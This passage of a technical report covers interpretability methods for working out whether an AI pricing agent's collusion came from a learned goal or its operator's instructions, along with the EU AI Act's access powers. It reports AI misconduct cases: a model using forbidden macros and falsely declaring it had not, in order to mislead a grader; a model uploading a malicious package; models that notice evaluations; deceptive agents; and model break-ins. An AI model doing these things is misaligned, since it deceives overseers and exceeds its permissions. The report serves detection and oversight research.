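METR's later agreement with Anthropic is broader in some respects. It covers the break-ins by Anthropic's models and includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR considers necessary. Anthropic's summary of the terms mentions access to transcripts and employees but not to weights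 or activations. METR's list of updates, which runs to November 5, 2026, shows no findings from this work. The list omits the Hugging Face report, so this is only weak evidence that no findings exist.

### What the European Commission can demand

All of this access depended on the developer's consent. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission some power to require access from providers of general-purpose AI models, including developers of large language models.

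Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation that the Act requires these developers to keep, such as records of a model's design, training process and data, and any further information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks from the most capable models. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can request access through a programming interface or other appropriate technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses access to the model or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

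Neither article mentions weights or activations. An ordinary programming interface returns only the model's output, and source code can't produce the model's activations without the trained weights, so a demand for activations would have to rest on the phrase about other technical means. The more natural reading seems to be that the Commission can ask for access to activations when an evaluation needs it, perhaps by having the developer run the tools. Article 92 is worded openly and already covers source code, which companies guard closely. A developer might object that lawmakers would have named weights here if they had meant to include them, as they did where the Act deals with open models. These powers have applied only since August 2026, so there is little practice to settle the question.

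The two articles would also be hard to use in the retailer's case. The Commission could use them only to check the developer's compliance with the AI Act or to investigate a systemic risk, and a price agreement over household goods may involve neither. The articles also don't cover the retailer's own prompts and score sheets, which a competition authority would have to obtain under its own powers or through a court.

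## Reading goal-like content from activations

If the developer lets investigators run the exact model on the full text of the retailer's negotiation, they can recompute the activations behind the first message to a rival. These activations are long lists of numbers, which several tools can translate into a score, a set of labelled features or a description in English. The conclusions an investigator can draw depend on how the tool produced its output.

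### Linear probes

A linear probe gives each activation a score:

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the activation at one layer and token, $w$ is a list of numbers the same length as $h$, and $b$ is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in $h$ by the matching number in $w$, sums the products, and adds $b$ to get the score. The score rises as the activation extends further in the direction $w$.

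Labelled examples determine $w$ and $b$. For the pricing case, these might be activations from the last token of 500 passages in which an agent coordinates with a competitor and 500 in which it competes. A standard formula, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, turns each score into a probability of coordination. An optimizer then adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimize

$$-\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\right]$$

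where $y_i$ is 1 for a coordinating passage and 0 for a competing one. This penalizes the probe heavily for being confident and wrong. The model's own weights don't change.

For example, suppose each activation has only three numbers and training has produced $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and $b = -1$. An activation of $(1.2, 0.4, 0.6)$ scores $2.4 - 0.4 + 0.3 - 1 = 1.3$, which gives a probability of about 0.79. An activation of $(0.3, 0.9, 0.2)$ scores $-1.2$, which gives a probability of about 0.23. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags the first activation but not the second.

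If the probe also works on passages it was not trained on, investigators can claim that activations at this layer contain information that distinguishes coordination from competition in passages of this kind. A high score in the disputed episode then means the activation resembles those from the coordinating examples.

Deception is an obvious property to probe for in a misconduct case. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple material, such as contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes in more realistic situations, including one in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct concealed insider trading. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, and it caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive ones. They still considered this insufficient for a robust defence against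 deception.

The 1% false-alarm rate may not apply to the retailer's case, because it comes from chats unrelated to deception. Lawful negotiators often bluff about their costs or their lowest price, so a probe might raise many more false alarms on price talks. Investigators would need to measure the rate on lawful negotiations by the same model.

A deception score also doesn't identify a goal. An agent might deceive in pursuit of a learned goal or because its operator told it to, and the probe could give both cases the same score. If the retailer's agents agreed on minimum prices openly, the scores might stay low throughout the offence.

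### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder does not need labelled examples. In a common design, it first converts the activation $h$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $f$, then uses these to build an approximation $\hat h$ of the original:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or active to some degree. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. The approximation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimize

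$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many or strong features. Without the second term, the network could spread each concept across thousands of weakly active features. A larger $\lambda$ gives shorter descriptions but less accurate reconstructions.

The method relies on the hypothesis that a network can represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions if only a few are present at once. For example, while the pricing agent processes an offer on detergent, perhaps a few dozen features out of a hundred thousand are active.

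People or other models label a feature based on the passages where it is most active, and Sharkey and colleagues stress that such a label is a hypothesis. One way to test it is to use the label to predict how active the feature will be on new passages. Even a label that passes this test describes what activates the feature, but an investigator mainly wants to know how the feature affects the agent's next action.

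Some features match a concept closely. Sharkey and colleagues mention one that tracked whether sentences were grammatically acceptable more accurately than the dataset's official labels. More often, no small set of features captures the concept researchers want. The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on its training text. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text tended to lack good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats had them. One trained on web pages might likewise have no feature for what an agent is trying to achieve in a negotiation.

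The reconstruction can also leave out a lot. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, the model predicted only as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power. The dictionary could miss whatever drives the price offers, so failing to find a "margin" feature is weak evidence that the model has nothing like one.

A positive result supports the claim that a feature usually active on text about, say, price agreements was active at particular tokens in the negotiation. The feature could be active whether the agent is proposing an agreement or recalling that such agreements are illegal.

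### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that researchers can't directly grade a description of an activation because nobody knows what the activation encodes. NLAs are therefore designed around testing whether the activation can be rebuilt from the description.

The two halves of an NLA, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only these paragraphs.

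The verbalizer has never received an activation in this position, so at first it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained it to produce summaries, written by another model, of the text leading up to each activation. They then trained the two copies together to reconstruct activations, with a penalty to discourage the verbalizer from producing unreadable text.

They measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

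$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over many examples. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The initial summaries reached about 0.3 to 0.4 and the finished NLAs 0.6 to 0.8, so even a good NLA leaves a fifth or more of the variation unexplained.

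This training doesn't reward the verbalizer for being truthful, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code in which innocent-looking phrases carry hidden information. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text. The descriptions also generally agreed with sparse autoencoder features. But they contained many false claims about the model's input text, and further training didn't reduce these.

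The most thorough check concerned whether a model suspects it is being tested. No one can observe this suspicion directly, so the researchers changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken it. The NLA descriptions mentioned testing more often on real evaluations than on ordinary use, and generally less often after the researchers made the evaluation prompts more realistic. These mentions also changed in the expected direction when the researchers steered the model's activations towards or away from the idea of a test. Anthropic reports signs of this awareness on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. These percentages are useful only for comparing conditions and don't measure how sure the model was.

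Other examples come closer to misconduct. In a training task with instructions not to use macros, Claude Mythos Preview used one and added a line to its script declaring that it hadn't, which resembles falsifying a record. Its written output gave no reason for the false line, but the NLA descriptions suggested one. They referred to a presumed grader and described the line as a trick to mislead it.

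In an even simpler test, the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions showed that the model had registered which numbers earned one. Without the system prompt, it always gave an odd number. The NLA had therefore correctly identified a target that came from the context. If the NLA described the retailer's agent as seeking a higher margin score, the description would fit an agent pursuing the metric it was given at least as well as one with a learned goal of profit.

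Where a description appears in the transcript also matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive, since a plan should have shown up earlier. Investigators could likewise check whether descriptions of the pricing agent's activations suggest an agreement before it starts writing to its rival, or only after it has written the offer.

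An NLA by itself can show at most that an activation probably encoded some theme. The evidence is stronger if the theme recurs over several neighbouring tokens and another method also finds it. The absence of a theme is much weaker evidence. An NLA produces hundreds of tokens for every activation, so running it on an entire long transcript takes too much compute. In a test of whether a model would resort to blackmail, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response of several thousand tokens, and their NLA detected awareness of testing less often than the model openly stated it. Results can also depend on the layer. In an audit of a model with a planted motive, explanations from an NLA trained just before the model's midpoint mentioned the motive, while those from NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned only some of the habits it produced.

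### Asking questions about an activation

An investigator may prefer to ask a specific question, such as "Is the agent trying to raise prices?" Activation oracles are language models trained to answer such questions about an activation. The training examples use conversations in which researchers already know the answer. For example, one conversation includes an early instruction for the model to bring up quantum mechanics in its next reply. The researchers take an activation from the conversation, ask the oracle what the model will talk about, and train the oracle to give the known answer.

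Before this stage, developers can train the oracle to read activations more generally. One method trains it to reproduce the words that came just before the activation. Another initializes it from an NLA's verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that both helped, and that the first often worked as well as the second and took less compute.

The researchers were cautious about the results, partly because simply rewording a question moved the scores by about 10 percentage points in either direction. Their oracles also gave confident false answers. One oracle, when asked about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

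An oracle's answer can also come from the question rather than the activation. If an investigator asks whether the pricing agent wants a high margin, "yes" is a plausible answer whatever the activation contains. An NLA description that mentions margins is better evidence because no question suggested them. An oracle is therefore more useful for comparisons, such as whether the same question gets a different answer at the first offer than at a hundred routine price changes.

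### The template lens

The template lens compares an activation with those that usually come before a particular word. To build a template for "probably", researchers run the model on a large collection of text, find the places where "probably" occurs, and save the activation just before each one. They then average these activations:

$$t_{\text{word}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

The lens scores a new activation by how closely it resembles this average. A high score for "probably" means the model is in a state like the one in which "probably" tends to come next, even if it goes on to write something else.

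Anthropic used the lens on the transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package while describing the real internet as a simulation. In the sentences that made this claim, words of uncertainty such as "probably" and "perhaps" had elevated scores at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The difference is small, so it is weaker evidence of hidden doubt than the 11.6% figure alone might suggest. Anthropic considers its readings from inside the model only weakly suggestive.

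In the pricing case, a high score for "profit" would show that the activation resembled those that usually precede the word. But "profit" can follow both "our aim is to increase" and "last week the store made no", and a score for a single word isn't enough to distinguish these contexts.

The Jacobian lens is a related tool that estimates how much an activation raises the chance of the model producing a given word later on. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, describes it as likely to be useful but limited for investigating models in practice. The review gives the example of generating hypotheses about unusual behaviour, which is also roughly what the template lens can do.

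### Decoding a goal in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues tested how far readings of this kind can explain an agent's pursuit of a goal. Their agent, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, moved one step at a time through square grids, 7 to 15 cells wide, with varying numbers of walls. At each step it received the whole grid as text, with one symbol for itself and another for the goal. The researchers prompted it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible.

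In the initial behavioural tests, the agent made fewer optimal moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start with the goal made no statistically significant difference, so the agent wasn't just favouring one direction.

Another test added a key that served no purpose. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt. The retailer's investigators would look for this kind of conflict, but the explanation is a conjecture based on behaviour alone.

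They then trained probes on activations taken just before the agent began its written reasoning and just after it finished. To recover a map of the grid, they gave a probe an activation and the coordinates of one cell, and had it classify the cell as the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. A linear probe was right only 39% of the time on grids 11 cells wide. A small two-layer neural network reached almost 76%, which suggests that the model doesn't store the map as simple directions in its activations.

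The probe correctly labelled the true goal cell 83 to 99% of the time, depending on grid size, but it often gave neighbouring cells the same label, so the decoded maps were blurry. The cell it rated most likely was on average less than two steps from the true goal, even on the largest grids.

Another probe estimated the number of steps to the goal, and a third predicted up to ten of the agent's next moves at once. Reasoning changed what they could recover:

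| What the probe predicted | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of a cell | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Distance to the goal | Off by 3.2 steps on average | Off by 2.7 steps on average |
| Next move | 42% correct | 66% correct |

Random guessing would get the next move right 25% of the time. Longer plans were much harder to decode. The best probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly in only 7% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. After reasoning, the activations contained more information about the next move and less about the surroundings. For the pricing agent, this suggests taking readings both before and after the chain of thought, because an activation from just before the offer may mostly encode the wording of the message.

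Arghal and colleagues compared the internal evidence with the agent's behaviour by calculating the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map. About 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. They take this as evidence that many of the agent's errors came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of direction towards the goal.

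This interpretation is plausible but uncertain. Around 87% of the agent's moves were optimal on the real grid, so the real grid alone would have predicted its behaviour slightly better than the decoded map did. The agent also has only four possible moves, and often more than one is optimal, so some mistakes would match the decoded map by chance. The match improved when the researchers allowed several likely positions for the agent and the goal, but this presumably also made more moves count as correct.

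There is also little evidence that the agent used the information the probes decoded. The researchers replaced its activations at a single layer with those from a grid where the goal or the agent was in a different position. This never changed the agent's move in 456 runs, while replacing the activations at every layer always did.

The main limitation for attribution is that the goal was in the prompt. The probe may have found the goal cell because the agent was heading there, or only because the agent had read the symbol for it. Researchers could test this by showing the agent the same grid but telling it to go to another cell. If the probe still found the original goal cell equally well, it would be detecting the symbol's location rather than the agent's goal.

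### From a nearby target to a lasting aim

These tools can often recover what a passage is about, what kind of situation the model represents itself as being in, whether a response resembles known deception, and roughly where a nearby target lies. Attributing misconduct to a learned goal requires evidence of a lasting aim, and none of the results above detects one in a large deployed model.

Finding labelled examples is part of the difficulty. To train a probe for the aim of raising margins, investigators might compare activations from an agent instructed to raise margins with those from an agent instructed only to report them, but the resulting probe would detect the instruction. To train a probe for a learned goal, they would need models known to have that goal without being instructed to pursue it. In practice, these are mostly models in which researchers have planted the goal. It is uncertain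 whether a probe trained on a planted goal would detect one that arose by accident.

A more practical approach is to take the same reading in many contexts. Suppose a probe for high margins flags 30% of the tokens at which the retailer's agent is deciding what to do. If this falls to 2% under the instruction to stay close to the market average, the content probably came from the original instruction. If it stays at 25% with a new instruction, a new score and cleared notes, the content is much less likely to have come from the original instruction. But any agent that sets prices has some reason to represent margins, so the investigators would also need to compare the agent with a model that does the same job and doesn't offer rivals a price floor.

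An earlier checkpoint can provide this comparison if the developer kept one. Investigators give both versions the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other, so any difference must come from the weights. The difference may appear on text unrelated to the training that took place between the two checkpoints. If the newer version's activations are more strongly associated with profit on a passage about gardening, that training is a reasonable place to look for the source. This wouldn't show that the model was trying to make a profit, since training on business documents could have the same effect.

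Readings can also lead investigators to a cause in the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to prompts written entirely in English. The NLA descriptions showed that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language long before it switched, on very little evidence. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect, and then find, training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had been left in the original language. The descriptions guided their search, but the finding rests mainly on the data.

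Anthropic's assessment of the break-ins by its models reports no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task. Anthropic based this conclusion on the models' reasoning, re-runs, and internal readings from NLAs and the template lens. How much the internal readings add depends on how likely they were to detect such a goal if it existed. It is largely unknown how well these methods detect lasting aims in models of this size.

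## How readings mislead, and the controls that reveal it

Investigators who read a model's activations can also see an aim the model doesn't have. An interpretability illusion is a reading of a model's internals that looks meaningful but doesn't describe what the model computes. Researchers have documented several kinds, and most have a control, an additional test whose result should differ between an illusion and an accurate reading.

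### Probes that do the work themselves

An activation contains a lot of information, including which word the model is processing. A powerful probe can use the word's identity to memorize an answer for each word, even if the model never computes the property investigators are looking for.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a control for probes that memorize labels. They studied probes that identified a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. They reasoned that a probe could learn the random labels only by memorizing them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the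 random ones.

A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5, so its high accuracy was much weaker evidence about what ELMo had computed. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy.

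In the pricing case, investigators could give each rival a random label and apply it to every passage involving that rival. If the probe predicts these labels nearly as well as the real ones, it may have learned only which rivals the agent coordinated with. That result wouldn't be conclusive, though. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe scored 74% on random part-of-speech labels, although it did well on a different test. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain no information about random labels. Activations identify the word, and the word alone determines its label.

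A probe may also track something that merely accompanies the property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes trained to predict which activations from a chain of thought would work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and retrained the probes. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

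The retailer's agent may likewise make its offers late in a conversation, so the comparison passages should come from the same stage. They should also use the same vocabulary and include some in which the agent refuses to agree to a price floor, because a probe that flags those refusals is detecting the topic.

### Labels that fit only the examples inspected

A label based on the most activating passages may fit only the dataset they came from. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the passages that most activated single neurons in BERT, an early language model, suggested conflicting meanings in different datasets. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) attribute this to neurons that respond to more than one thing.

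Suppose the 20 passages that most strongly activate a feature in the retailer's emails all concern price agreements. In legal documents, the top passages might be about divorce settlements, and in sports reports they might be about drawn matches. The feature would then have more to do with two sides ending a contest than with collusion. Investigators should therefore fix the label "price agreement" in advance and test it on text from other sources. The test should cover weak activations as well as strong ones, and near misses such as lawful supply contracts.

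### Interventions through a dormant pathway

Interventions are often better evidence than readings, but they can create a cause that wasn't operating before. Makelov and colleagues showed how this can happen in activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. A precise version copies only the part that lies along one direction $v$:

$$h_B' = h_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

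Here $h_B$ is the activation in the run that researchers alter, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ measure how far the activations in the two runs extend along $v$.

In a toy example, activations have only two numbers. The first number records whether a rival has written to the agent, but later layers don't use it. Raising the second number makes the agent offer a price floor. The activation is $(1, 0)$ in a first run, where a rival has written, and $(-1, 0)$ in a second run, where none has. If investigators patch from the first run into the second along $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, the second run's activation becomes $(0, 1)$, and the agent offers a price floor because the second number has risen from 0 to 1.

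The second number was zero throughout the real negotiation, so it can't have produced the offer, but the investigators might still conclude that $v$ represents a readiness to collude. Makelov and colleagues call such a pathway dormant. They reported examples in GPT-2, a small language model, on tasks such as deciding which of two people in a sentence receives a bottle of milk.

Their test splits $v$ into a part that the next computation can use and a part that it can't, then patches only the usable part. In the example, the usable part is the second number, which is the same in both runs, so the effect disappears.

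In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these results as facts about how networks represent information. They also show that the test can fail a direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine. In a toy network that copies its input through one of three hidden units, fully patching that unit correctly changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching only the usable part raises it to just 1.8, a fifth of the effect.

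Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. When Makelov and colleagues patched directions in the suspect layers, the model switched to the predicted name at most 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had relied instead on how far the patch shifted the model's preference between the two names.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) observe in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that the dispute depends on what an explanation is for. A direction that reliably controls behaviour may be useful to a developer even if it works through a dormant pathway. Attribution requires more because it concerns what caused a particular episode. Investigators shouldn't automatically discard a direction that fails the test, but they need separate evidence that the pathway was active during the recorded negotiation.

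### Several explanations for one network

Two incompatible explanations can both pass every test that investigators try. Statisticians call a question non-identifiable when the available evidence can't single out one answer.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every circuit, meaning every part of it that connects inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. On average, each had 535.8 consistent interpretations of the logical steps its neurons performed.

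They also worked in the other direction, starting with two of the 56 XOR algorithms they had listed and searching the network for neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

In further experiments, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The number fell when a network had to learn several functions at once. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently from toy networks. But they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network trained to recognize handwritten digits, so size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem.

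*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a simple case in which either of two pathways is enough to produce the behaviour. In the retailer's model, one pathway might carry the order to maximize margin and the other a learned goal of profit. If each pathway reproduces all the offers by itself, investigators may blame the retailer if they test the first pathway first, or the developer if they start with the second. To find both, they would have to switch on each pathway separately in a situation where the agent normally makes no offer. They should report every explanation they still can't rule out.

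Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic that there is one correct explanation. They require an explanation to match a network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs, and they argue that the ideal explanation is unique. Even if they are right, investigators still need evidence to distinguish that explanation from the alternatives.

### Structure in random networks

Some methods find apparent structure in networks that have learned nothing. The *Dead Salmons* paper takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to what the people were feeling. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance. Searching for collusion in a dictionary of 100,000 features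 carries the same risk. At the usual 5% threshold, about 5,000 features would appear linked to the price offers even if none were.

Correcting for the number of tests doesn't remove every false finding. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an experiment in which probes used BERT's activations to distinguish positive from negative film reviews. The probes did far better than chance at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Even a random network's activations carry information about the words it received, and the words of a review reveal a lot about its sentiment.

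The comparison gives a simple significance test:

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

where $B$ is the number of randomized networks and $k$ is how many of them score at least as well as the trained one. With 20 randomized networks and none scoring as well, $p$ is about 0.048. If three do, it is about 0.19.

Suppose a coordination probe is right 90% of the time on the retailer's model and 86% on randomized copies. Only the extra four points are evidence of anything the model learned. Some probes do pass this control. In another of the paper's experiments, probes for the locations of named places worked significantly better on a trained model's final layers than on randomized ones.

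Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of the same models. A language model wrote a label for each feature and then used the label to judge where the feature was active. The labels often worked about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, especially at larger sizes. However, features from the random models tended to respond to only one or a few words. The label "price agreement" could therefore score well for a feature that is active only on the word "agreement", without showing that the model had learned anything about collusion.

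For attribution, an earlier checkpoint is often a more informative comparison than a random network. If the coordination probe works equally well on a copy of the model saved before it was trained on simulated businesses, that training probably didn't create the representation, though it could still have changed how the model uses it.

### Descriptions that repeat or invent

Besides making false claims, an NLA may paraphrase text that anyone can read. Such a description can still score moderately well, as happened with the summaries that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to start training. If the NLA describes the retailer's agent as trying to raise margins, it may just be restating the system prompt.

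To check whether the NLA is just paraphrasing the transcript, investigators could give another language model only the transcript up to the same token and ask it to describe what the agent is considering. If that description also mentions a price agreement, the NLA has added little to the transcript. Comparing NLA descriptions for the disputed model and an earlier checkpoint can also help, although an NLA trained on one version may describe the other inaccurately.

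Investigators need other checks to detect invented claims. They could run the NLA on a few hundred activations from routine restocking and count how often it mentions collusion. They could also check its claims about matters of record, such as which product the agents were discussing. If many of these are wrong, its claims about motive deserve less trust. Even if these are correct, the NLA could be summarizing the negotiation accurately and inventing the motive.

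### Recognizing wrongdoing and wanting it

Even a representation that investigators have identified correctly may not reveal a motive. An agent has to recognize a price-fixing offer to refuse it, so the activations of an agent that refuses may represent price-fixing just as strongly as those of an agent that accepts.

Russell Poldrack discussed the same difficulty in brain imaging in an influential 2006 paper. Inferring a mental process from brain activity, such as fear from activity in a region that fear activates, is known as reverse inference. The activity can be weak evidence of fear, even if fear always activates the region, because many other mental processes may activate it too.

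Suppose a "price-fixing" feature is active in 95% of runs in which the pricing agent pursues an illegal agreement. If the feature is also active in 90% of runs in which the agent refuses one, it barely distinguishes the two. Investigators should therefore take the same reading when the model turns down an offer, reports one to a manager, or reviews another company's emails for violations. If the reading looks the same in these cases as in the disputed negotiation, it probably shows only that the model recognizes price-fixing. A finding of intent would need a reading that differs between recognizing price-fixing and pursuing it.

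### The shortage of labelled cases

To test whether a reading separates such cases, investigators need examples in which they already know the model's motive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack such examples for strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. Labelling a case requires knowing what the model believes and wants, which is much of what researchers hoped to learn from the detector. They also describe three explanations other than strategic deception for apparently deceptive behaviour.

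A model may learn to mislead people because training rewards the behaviour, without any idea of what those people will believe. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities but penalizing it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. This could be a plan to hide the bias or just a habit that training reinforced.

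**Role-play.** In one test prompt, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach but also described its posture and racing adrenaline, as if writing fiction. The insider-trading scenario that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used to test their deception probes also assigns the model a character, a trading bot called Alpha. Their probes may therefore have detected the model playing its assigned character.

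**Changed beliefs.** Smith and colleagues used a system prompt to tell Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. The first prompt may have changed what the model believed, in which case its claim to be Qwen was honest.

If the retailer's agent falsely told a rival that the retailer's costs had risen, investigators would face the same uncertainty. The statement could have been a calculated lie, a stock phrase from negotiations in the agent's training data, part of a character the agent was playing, or an honest mistake based on bad cost figures.

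Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem and expect each to help only partly. Researchers could label a case as deceptive when the model writes out its intention to deceive, but a probe trained on these labels might learn to detect the writing, and cases of silent deception would count as honest. Researchers could also train a model to hold a particular belief, but such training sometimes fails, so they would have to verify that it had worked. Uncertainty about goals also makes beliefs harder to infer. Observers can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety and infer its beliefs from what it does, but they may be unsure of both the goals and the beliefs of a language model.

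Detectors might still work. Smith and colleagues accept that a probe trained on simple cases might generalize to strategic deception, but they object that nobody can yet demonstrate it. Smolin and Wilder's success at inferring beliefs from capable models' answers partly addresses this objection, but questioning is least reliable when a model is maintaining a lie. A model's actions may provide better labels than its answers. If the pricing agent recorded a price floor in its notes and then told an auditor that it set prices independently, investigators would have good grounds to label the statement a known falsehood, though they would still need other evidence for why the agent made it.

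Models may also come to evade readings of this kind.

### Controls that a report should show

Investigators who use a reading only to decide where to look next don't need all of these controls. A report that offers a reading as evidence should include every row that applies to its methods.

| What the report should show | Result that weakens the finding |
|---|---|
| How many layers, tokens, features and probes the investigators tried, and which analyses they fixed before examining the disputed episode | The finding disappears after a correction for the number of tests |
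| The probe's accuracy on new passages, on random labels, and on passages matched for topic, wording and position | It does nearly as well on random labels, or flags refusals |
| How well each feature's label predicts activity in text from other sources | The label works only on the original dataset |
| The same analysis on randomized networks and, where one exists, an earlier checkpoint | The results are similar to those for the disputed model |
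| The effect of each intervention, and evidence that the pathway was active in the recorded episode | The pathway was dormant at the time |
| A description written from the transcript alone, and NLA descriptions of routine activity | The same claims appear in either |
| Readings from cases in which the model recognized wrongdoing and didn't take part | They look the same as in the disputed episode |
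| The evidence for labelling each training example as deceptive or goal-directed | Reflex, role-play or a changed belief fits equally well |
| How much the results vary across repeated runs, datasets and wordings of a question | The conclusion depends on one choice |
| Every explanation that still fits, including those that blame the other company | The evidence can't separate the operator's instructions from a learned goal |

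## Testing whether the representation caused the conduct and came from training

Suppose investigators have found a direction for high margins in the retailer's model, and the direction has passed its controls. They still don't know whether the agent used the direction when it wrote to rivals, whether the direction would persist under other instructions, or which company's training produced it. To find out, they have to change something and run the model again.

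### Steering, ablation and patching

Researchers often find a direction by averaging activations over two sets of examples and subtracting one average from the other. Here the sets might be runs in which the agent pursues a high margin and matched runs in which it doesn't. They then scale the result to length one and call it $r$. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formulas for steering and ablation:

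$$x' = x + \alpha r \qquad\qquad x' = x - (x \cdot r)\,r$$

Here $x$ is the activation at one token and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The product $x \cdot r$ measures how far the activation extends along $r$, and ablation subtracts that multiple of $r$. For example, if $x = (3, 1)$ and $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $x \cdot r = 2.6$. Steering with $\alpha = 2$ gives $(4.2, 2.6)$, and ablation gives $(1.44, -1.08)$, which has no component along $r$.

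Ablation can do more damage than intended. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) warns that the remaining activation may not be meaningful, and reports that ablation made one model produce nonsense. Investigators could instead set the component along $r$ to its average value during routine pricing.

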